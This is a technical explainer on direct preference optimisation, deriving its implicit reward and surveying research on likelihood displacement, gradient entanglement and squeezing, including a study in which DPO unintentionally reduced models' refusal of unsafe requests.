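# Alternatives to the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

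## How DPO turns a language model into a reward function

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or machine judge preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, in which developers first trained a separate network to score responses and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO drops both the separate network and the reinforcement learning, and takes the score from the language model itself. A response has a high reward if the model in training gives it more probability than a frozen earlier copy does.

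Researchers have argued about DPO's implicit reward since it was introduced. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so training can widen that difference while the preferred response becomes less probable. This side effect has prompted a long series of replacement losses. Their changes are hard to follow without knowing the original reward and why it has its rather odd form.

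DPO is still in everyday use. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, trained with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then DPO. During the DPO stage, the average score on their development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Other models go through these stages in a different order. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the training of the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which went through DPO before reinforcement learning.

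### Preference pairs and the older pipeline

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model in training is called a *policy* when treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and is written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Response probabilities are tiny, so practitioners use the *log-probability* instead, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, in nats (the units of the natural logarithm). A 50-token response with a log-probability of −100 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which is not unusual because it corresponds to a typical token probability of about 13.5%.

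Preference training normally starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of each token in a set of good answers. A frozen copy of this starting model is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Fine-tuning on good answers requires somebody to write them, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. A *preference pair* records such a judgement and consists of a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the starting model produces both responses and human labellers choose between them. Current practice doesn't always rely on human labellers. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, developers took the winning response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the losing one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B, on the heuristic that the larger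 model's answer is better. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes sampling two responses from the current policy and ranking them with a reward model, which brings back a separate scoring network to supply the labels. DPO's mathematics applies to all of these pairs, but "preferred" means something different in each case.

To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance of a judge preferring the first, written $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, is

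$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities as they were. Comparisons carry information about differences in reward and none about its level, a fact on which the whole derivation of DPO turns.

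In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit an explicit reward model to the pairs. This is typically the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ on average over the data. They then train the policy to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

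$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and positive otherwise, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd text that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists both dangers among the reasons for the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls the reference policy a behavioural prior that keeps optimisation close to a model that already produces plausible language.

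Developers usually optimise this objective with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs fresh samples from the policy throughout training. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once for this pipeline and two for DPO. Lambert notes that DPO's reference model need not be in memory during training if developers compute and store its log-probabilities over the dataset beforehand, which halves peak memory.

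### From a reward to a policy, and back again

DPO starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Because the KL term is itself an average over the policy's own responses, both terms fit under one expectation, and the task is to maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

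The next move is to absorb the reward into the denominator of the fraction. The product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ is positive for every response but does not add up to one, so it needs a normalising constant, the partition function

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, which one can call $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

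In these terms, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This result is older than DPO, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) credits it to 2010 work by Peters and others.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt had only two possible responses, equally probable under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal policy would give the better response a probability of 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 0.1$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model.

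For a real language model nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response that the model could produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{250}$ responses of exactly fifty tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

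The first term is $\beta$ times the *log-ratio*, the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and it takes one run of each model to compute. The second is the intractable one, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. On subtraction $\beta \log Z(x)$ disappears:

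$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The remaining formula for human choices contains no reward model. Training replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is DPO's *implicit reward*. Lambert remarks that people often mistake DPO for a method that only trains a policy, when its loss is an ordinary reward-model loss with the policy as the reward model.

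### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

To justify dropping the term, Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences because $f(x)$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They also lead to the same best policy under the KL-regularised objective, because $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ multiplies both the numerator and the partition function and so cancels. It is therefore enough to recover any one reward function in the right class.

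Their theorem states that each class has a member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives this member. A further proposition shows that it is unique. If two such rewards differed by $f(x)$, one policy would equal the other times $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both policies must sum to one over all responses, so $f(x)$ must be zero.

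In the example with two responses and $\beta = 1$, the rewards 1 and 0 give $\log Z = 0.62$, and the member that DPO can express has rewards 0.38 and −0.62, which still differ by 1. DPO's form sets the level of the rewards so that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses equals one. A policy cannot give every response a positive implicit reward, because any probability that one response gains has to come from others.

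The theorem concerns what the form can represent and does not show that training finds the reward behind the labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) sets out a lemma that any policy, good or bad, is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, provided it avoids responses to which the reference model gives zero probability. Only the fit to the preference pairs therefore ties the implicit reward to anybody's judgement. The implicit reward also changes during training, whereas the reward in RLHF is fixed once the reward model is ready. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) makes this point about a related method, in which policy and reward correspond at each setting of the parameters, so updating the parameters changes both. It is also disputed whether the derivation's assumptions hold well enough in practice for the log-ratio to be called a reward.

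### The loss, its gradient and the constant beta

The *reward margin* of a pair is the implicit reward of the winning response minus that of the losing one:

$$m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

DPO's loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and training minimises its average over the dataset. The policy normally starts out identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio and margin is initially zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693.

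The gradient shows what a training step does. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin rises by $\beta$ for each nat added to the winning response's log-probability and falls by $\beta$ for each nat added to the losing one's; the reference model, being frozen, contributes nothing. Putting these together,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

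(The last line of the derivation in the DPO paper's appendix prints the sigmoid with its argument reversed. The version in the paper's main text, which Lambert also derives, is the correct one.)

Gradient descent steps against this gradient, so it pushes the winning response's log-probability up and the losing one's down. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. It multiplies both responses' gradients, with opposite signs, so in the terms used for comparing losses, DPO gives the two responses the same incentive weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor starts at 0.05. It is 0.088, near its ceiling of 0.1, for a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by 2, and 0.005 for a pair ranked correctly by 3. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because they found that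 a naive version without it can make the language model degenerate. Even with equal incentive weights, the two log-probabilities can change by different amounts, because the two gradients can differ in size and direction and both act on the same parameters.

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty in the objective, and in the loss it converts nats of log-ratio into the units of the Bradley-Terry model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 nats before the margin reaches 1 and the predicted preference reaches 73%. At $\beta = 0.5$, 2 nats are enough. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the policy to move far from the reference model before the loss on a pair levels off, which corresponds to a weak KL penalty in the objective. The Bradley-Terry assumption determines the scale of the reward; the objective alone does not, because dividing the reward and $\beta$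 by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested two families of models fine-tuned from 7-billion-parameter models. Lowering β, which weakens the constraint, generally raised their scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, until the constraint became too weak. Lambert thinks the best value depends on the model and the data.

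The first experiments suggested that DPO's shortcut did not hurt performance. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward, and compared methods over 22 training runs. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. They also trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. However, the models were small, and Rafailov and colleagues chose the PPO baselines themselves. Lambert cites several later comparisons that put reinforcement learning methods slightly ahead, and attributes DPO's continued popularity to its simplicity.

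### Log-probability, reward and margin in one pair

This example uses made-up but plausible numbers for a single pair to show how the quantities relate. The winning response has 50 tokens, the losing one has 40, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Policy A is the model after some training.

| | Winning response | Losing response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −100 | −90 |
| Log-probability, policy A | −98 | −95 |
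| Log-ratio | +2 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The reward margin for policy A is $0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.7$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a probability of $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$ that a judge would prefer the winning response. The loss is $-\log 0.668$, about 0.403, down from 0.693 before training. The gradient factor is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.7)$, about 0.033, down from 0.05.

Policy A succeeds by DPO's measure, but it would still generate the losing response about 20 times as often as the winning one, because the losing response's log-probability is 3 nats higher. Under the reference model the ratio was about 22,000 to one, partly because the losing response is shorter and each extra token lowers a response's probability. The implicit reward depends only on how much a response's log-probability has changed from the reference model, so it can rank a pair correctly even when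 the policy gives the losing response a higher probability.

For the same reason, an implicit reward has meaning only relative to its reference model. If a developer froze policy A and used it as the reference for a second round of training, both rewards in the table would drop to zero without any change in what the model writes. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) encounters this problem because it trains one model on several preference objectives in turn, using each stage's result as the reference for the next. To keep the margins comparable, it measures them all against the original base model.

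The margin depends on the two responses' log-ratios only through their difference. Policy A reaches 0.7 with a winning response that has gained 2 nats and a losing one that has lost 5, but the margin, loss and gradient factor would be the same for any pair in which the winner's log-ratio is 7 nats higher, even if both log-ratios were negative. For this reason, standard DPO code logs the two implicit rewards separately. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin cannot tell whether the winning response has become more probable.

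## Why a larger reward margin can lower the probability of the winning response

Suppose policy B starts from the same reference model as policy A and trains on the same pair. After training, it assigns a log-probability of −105 to the winning response and −102 to the losing one, so both have become less probable.

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, winning response | −100 | −98 | −105 |
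| Log-probability, losing response | −90 | −95 | −102 |
| Log-ratio, winning response | 0 | +2 | −5 |
| Log-ratio, losing response | 0 | −5 | −12 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.403 |

The log-ratios of the winning and losing responses differ by 7 nats under both policies, so the margin, the loss and the gradient factor are the same. But policy A produces the winning response about 7 times as often as the reference model does, while policy B produces it about 1/150 as often.

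### Two conflicts between reward and log-probability

Policy B is a case of *likelihood displacement*, in which the winning response's log-probability falls while the preference loss also falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and applies it to single pairs and, by averaging over the winning responses, to whole datasets.

Policy A avoids displacement but still misranks the pair. It gives the winning response a higher implicit reward but a lower log-probability than the losing response (−98 against −95). Policy B misranks the pair by the same 3 nats. Under the reference model, the winning response's log-probability was 10 nats below the losing response's. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward margin of 0.7 closes 7 nats of that gap, whether the winning response's log-probability rises or the losing response's falls.

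Displacement can also occur without misranking. If the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −90 to the winning response and −100 to the losing one, a policy that assigns them −95 and −112 has displaced the winning response but still ranks the pair correctly.

### How often preference-trained models misrank pairs

Misranking matters because people sample responses from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the winning response at least as much probability as the losing one. They tested four open models from 2023 and 2024, two trained with DPO and two with RLHF, on validation data from AlpacaFarm, a set of preferences over chat responses. The models ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly.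 Length explains part of this, since winning responses are usually longer and therefore less probable. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raised the accuracy to 53% or 54%, still close to the 50% expected by chance.

Some misranking would remain even if training reached the exact optimum of the DPO objective. At that optimum, the difference between the two log-ratios equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of judges who prefer the winning response. In the running example, a 70% majority would give a difference of 8.5 nats, which is too small to overcome the reference model's 10-nat gap in favour of the losing response. That would take a majority of about 73%. Chen, Malladi and colleagues used the same formula to calculate the ranking accuracy each of the four models would have at the optimum. Without length normalisation, the median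 accuracy over different values of $\beta$ was between 93% and 99%, so the objective accounts for little of the shortfall. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote by the recorded raters as near-certainty.

The same team then tracked misranking in 1,000 training pairs while running DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. The pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the Pythia run they show in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mainly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

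This is unsurprising given the shape of the loss. If the reference model gives the winning response a log-probability $c$ nats lower than the losing one, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For a deficit of 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.313, but policies A and B have only reached 0.403. For a deficit of 50 nats, which long responses can easily produce, it must fall to 0.0067. By then the gradient factor has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.0007, so training on that pair has almost stopped.

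Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that a small DPO loss is weak evidence about which of two responses a model is more likely to produce. They trained on only one dataset, and they do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

### Why pushing one response down can pull the other down

Misranking persists because the reference model gives the winning response a much lower probability than the losing one, and the loss levels off before training reverses the order. Displacement, by contrast, occurs because training changes parameters that affect the log-probabilities of both responses.

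Let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses, and let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be their gradients with respect to the model's parameters. Each gradient points in the direction that raises its log-probability fastest. For any loss that depends on the two log-probabilities, gradient descent moves the parameters along $d_w s_w - d_l s_l$, where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the incentive weights. In DPO, both weights equal $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

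Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, treat training as a continuous flow, the limit of very small steps. The rate at which a log-probability changes is then the inner product of its gradient with the direction in which the parameters move:

$$\frac{dz_w}{dt} = d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\, s_w\!\cdot s_l, \qquad \frac{dz_l}{dt} = d_w\, s_w\!\cdot s_l - d_l\|s_l\|^2.$$

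The term $d_w\|s_w\|^2$ is the direct effect of training on the winning response and is positive. The term $d_l\, s_w\cdot s_l$ is a side effect of lowering the losing response's probability. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive, and lowering the losing response's probability also lowers the winning response's. The winning response's probability falls overall only if this side effect is larger than the direct effect.

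Suppose the gradients of the winning and losing responses' log-probabilities have norms 2 and 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their inner product is then $2 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 4.8$. With both weights set to 1, the winning log-probability changes at a rate of $4 - 4.8 = -0.8$ and the losing one at $4.8 - 9 = -4.2$. Both fall, but the losing one falls faster, so the margin in nats rises at a rate of 3.4. At the start of DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.05, which makes all three rates twenty times smaller but leaves their signs unchanged.

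With equal weights, the margin's rate of change is the common weight times $\|s_w - s_l\|^2$, which is never negative. DPO therefore widens the margin in every case below, but the probability of the winning response falls in only one of them.

| Norm of $s_w$ | Norm of $s_l$ | Cosine | Winning response | Losing response | Margin in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −4.2 | +3.4 |
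| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −6.0 | +7.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | +4.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |

In the last row, the winning response has the larger gradient and both responses become more probable, which would be a poor result for a developer trying to suppress a harmful answer. Rebalancing the weights also changes the outcome. In the first row, weighting the winning response 1.2 times as heavily as the losing one would be enough to stop its probability from falling.

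Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had earlier derived the same relation for a single step of gradient descent in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, and named it *gradient entanglement*. They showed that, under equal weights, the winning response's log-probability rises and the losing response's falls only if the inner product of their gradients is smaller than both squared norms. They often found that the losing response had the larger gradient, which makes both log-probabilities more likely to fall. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, both tended to fall.

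Gradients overlap strongly where the two responses share text. If the responses differ in one word and then continue identically, DPO pushes the tokens after that word up in one context and down in a very similar one. The push on a token's raw score is proportional to one minus its probability. If a shared token has probability 0.9 after the winning word and 0.7 after the losing word, the downward push is three times as strong as the upward push (0.3 versus 0.1). To the extent that the two contexts rely on the same parameters, the token loses probability in both. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this under the assumption that shared tokens are more predictable in the winning response, and the winning response loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

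In a test of this idea, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct label's log-probability rose when the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both responses ended with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they ended with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical in the two responses.

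The equations describe one preference pair at one instant. During training, other pairs change the same parameters, and the optimiser rescales the gradients before applying them. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore use the equations to explain which way the log-probabilities drift, and don't claim to predict their exact paths.

### Why some fall is expected after fine-tuning on winning responses

The choice of reference model gives a further reason to expect displacement. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, averaged the implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference model and obtained

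$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

This KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in the RLHF objective averages over the policy's. The divergence is positive whenever the two models differ, so the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses is then negative, however good those responses are.

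Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the winning responses in the preference data. If the reference model imitated these responses perfectly, they would be typical samples from it, and their average reward would also have to fall. A divergence of 5 nats would mean an average log-ratio of −5, which is the winning response's value under policy B.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues compared DPO runs of Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries with and without prior fine-tuning on the winning responses. With fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both winning and losing responses fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without it, average rewards showed little trend and the winning responses' rewards stayed above zero.

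*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) repeats a conclusion from other work that DPO inevitably makes winning responses less likely, but the identity does not support so strong a claim. The identity constrains an average over the reference model's samples. Real fine-tuning only brings those samples closer to the winning responses, so the winning responses in a particular dataset can still become more likely. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in base models that had not been fine-tuned first, so fine-tuning is not necessary for it. The argument is best taken as a reason not to treat every small fall in a winning response's probability as a fault.

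### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) plots the loss for a reference model that gives the winning response a probability of 0.4 and the losing one 0.1. A policy that cut these to 0.2 and 0.01 would have a lower loss than the reference model, because the ratio between them would rise from 4 to 20. The total probability of responses outside the pair would grow from 0.5 to 0.79, even though the preference data contain no judgement of those responses.

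In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) proposed the *squeezing effect* to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. The effect comes from the softmax, which turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent on the raw scores raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase, and tokens with smaller increases can lose probability.

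A made-up choice between four tokens shows that the effect of a step depends heavily on which token is pushed down. The last two columns each show the result of one step of the same size.

| Token | Before | After pushing down the fourth | After pushing down the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| Second | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| Third | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Fourth | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

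Pushing down an already improbable token frees less than one percentage point of probability, yet the most probable token gains ten, mostly from tokens that nobody had marked as bad. Pushing down the most probable token instead raises the probability of all the others. This squeezing effect is therefore a particular danger when losing responses are already improbable under the policy. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, also attributes the effect to losing responses that are easy to reject, because their gradient can stay large and noisy even when the loss on the pair is small.

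Squeezing alone does not lower the winning response's probability in this small example. If the step also pushed the second token up with equal weight, as DPO would if that token were the winner, that token's probability would rise to 41%. Each token in the example has its own adjustable score, but a language model computes its scores from shared parameters, so the upward push can partly cancel against the downward one, as in the flow equations. Gradient entanglement describes how the losing response's update affects the winning one, and squeezing describes how the same update redistributes probability over all possible responses.

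In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this redistribution of probability in Pythia-410M, trained with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. The log-probability of winning responses fell by 11.90 nats and that of losing responses by 26.35, so the gap between them widened by 14.45, while the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. The pattern matches squeezing well, although the model is very small and was trained for five or six epochs, the kind of long run that Ren and Sutherland warn about.

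It is less clear whether squeezing also determines what a model ends up writing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object that the squeezing analysis covers a single downward update, while DPO combines downward and upward updates over thousands of steps. They collected a finished model's responses to held-out prompts, then calculated at earlier checkpoints whether the winning and losing halves of the DPO gradient each made those responses more likely. For Pythia 2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, most of the movement towards the final responses came from the winning half on prompts like those in training, and the losing half had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the winning half contributed more early in training, but later the losing half moved the model towards its final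 responses and the winning half moved it away.

These results are evidence against the idea that the losing updates steadily determine the model's eventual answers. They don't show whether the winning responses in the training data lose probability during training, because the test tracks only the responses that the final model generates.

### When displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and *catastrophic* if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. They looked for both in a deliberately simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. The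 table gives average probabilities before training and at the lowest point during it.

| Model | Winning token | Losing token | Probability of the winning token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | a variant of "No"; variants of "yes" |
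| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

The largest fall in the winning response's probability, in the first row, is harmless because the responses that became more likely were "yes" with different capitalisation or a leading space, which mean the same thing. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" is more troubling because it made "Yes" more likely.

Razin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the geometry of the model's token vectors. The model scores a token by taking the inner product of the token's vector and an internal state that summarises the text so far. DPO pushes this state in the direction of the winning token's vector minus the losing token's, which can cancel much of the meaning the two tokens share.

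In a made-up example, a token's first coordinate represents agreement and its second represents emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1). A step equal to this difference changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. If their probabilities were 65%, 5% and 30% before the step, they would be about 44%, 1% and 55% after it. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

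This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' proof that the winning response becomes more probable when both responses are single tokens. Their proof assumes that only the model's final layer is trained and the internal state stays fixed, so it excludes the changes in that state that cause the reversal. However, the probability also rose for single-word responses in their GPT-2 experiment, so single-token responses do not always produce displacement.

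For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score that flags risky pairs before training. They add up the internal states along each response to get two vectors, $H_w$ for the winning response and $H_l$ for the losing one, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. Its formula has the same form as $s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_w\|^2$, the rate at which the winning response's log-probability falls under equal weights, but it uses the model's hidden states in place of the gradients $s_w$ and $s_l$. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset.

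To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took five subsets of 512 pairs, from least to most similar, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each. In all the models they tried, subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in the winning responses' log-probability. On the subset with the lowest scores, the winning responses became more likely. Earlier work had linked displacement to edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, but edit distance did not predict the falls. Shared wording may explain displacement in near-identical responses like the sentiment labels, but it predicts displacement poorly in ordinary chat data.

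The most serious harm appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both already trained to refuse many unsafe requests, and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the model generated two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and if both responses had the same label, a separate reward model picked the winner. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

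For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO was therefore mostly training the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and probability moved from refusals to compliance. Training only on pairs of compliant responses caused the same problem. The models had generated all these responses themselves, so using a model's own samples doesn't by itself prevent harmful displacement.

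The most effective remedy left DPO's loss unchanged and trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, which raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the winning response's log-probability also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less. However, filtering discards most of the data, since the benefit lasted only when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, and refusal rates fell again beyond that. The experiment also trained the models only to refuse, without trying to keep them helpful. In ordinary instruction-following, DPO has often improved models without such a filter, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement there is often benign.

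## Whether the log-ratio is a sound measure of reward

Policies A and B have the same reward margin, but the reward of the winning response is 0.2 under policy A and −0.5 under policy B. If the log-ratio measures how good a response is, at most one of these values can be right. DPO's derivation equates the log-ratio with a reward by assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the language model can express the optimal policy, and that the comparisons cover the responses that matter.

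### Judges' choices and the responses they compare

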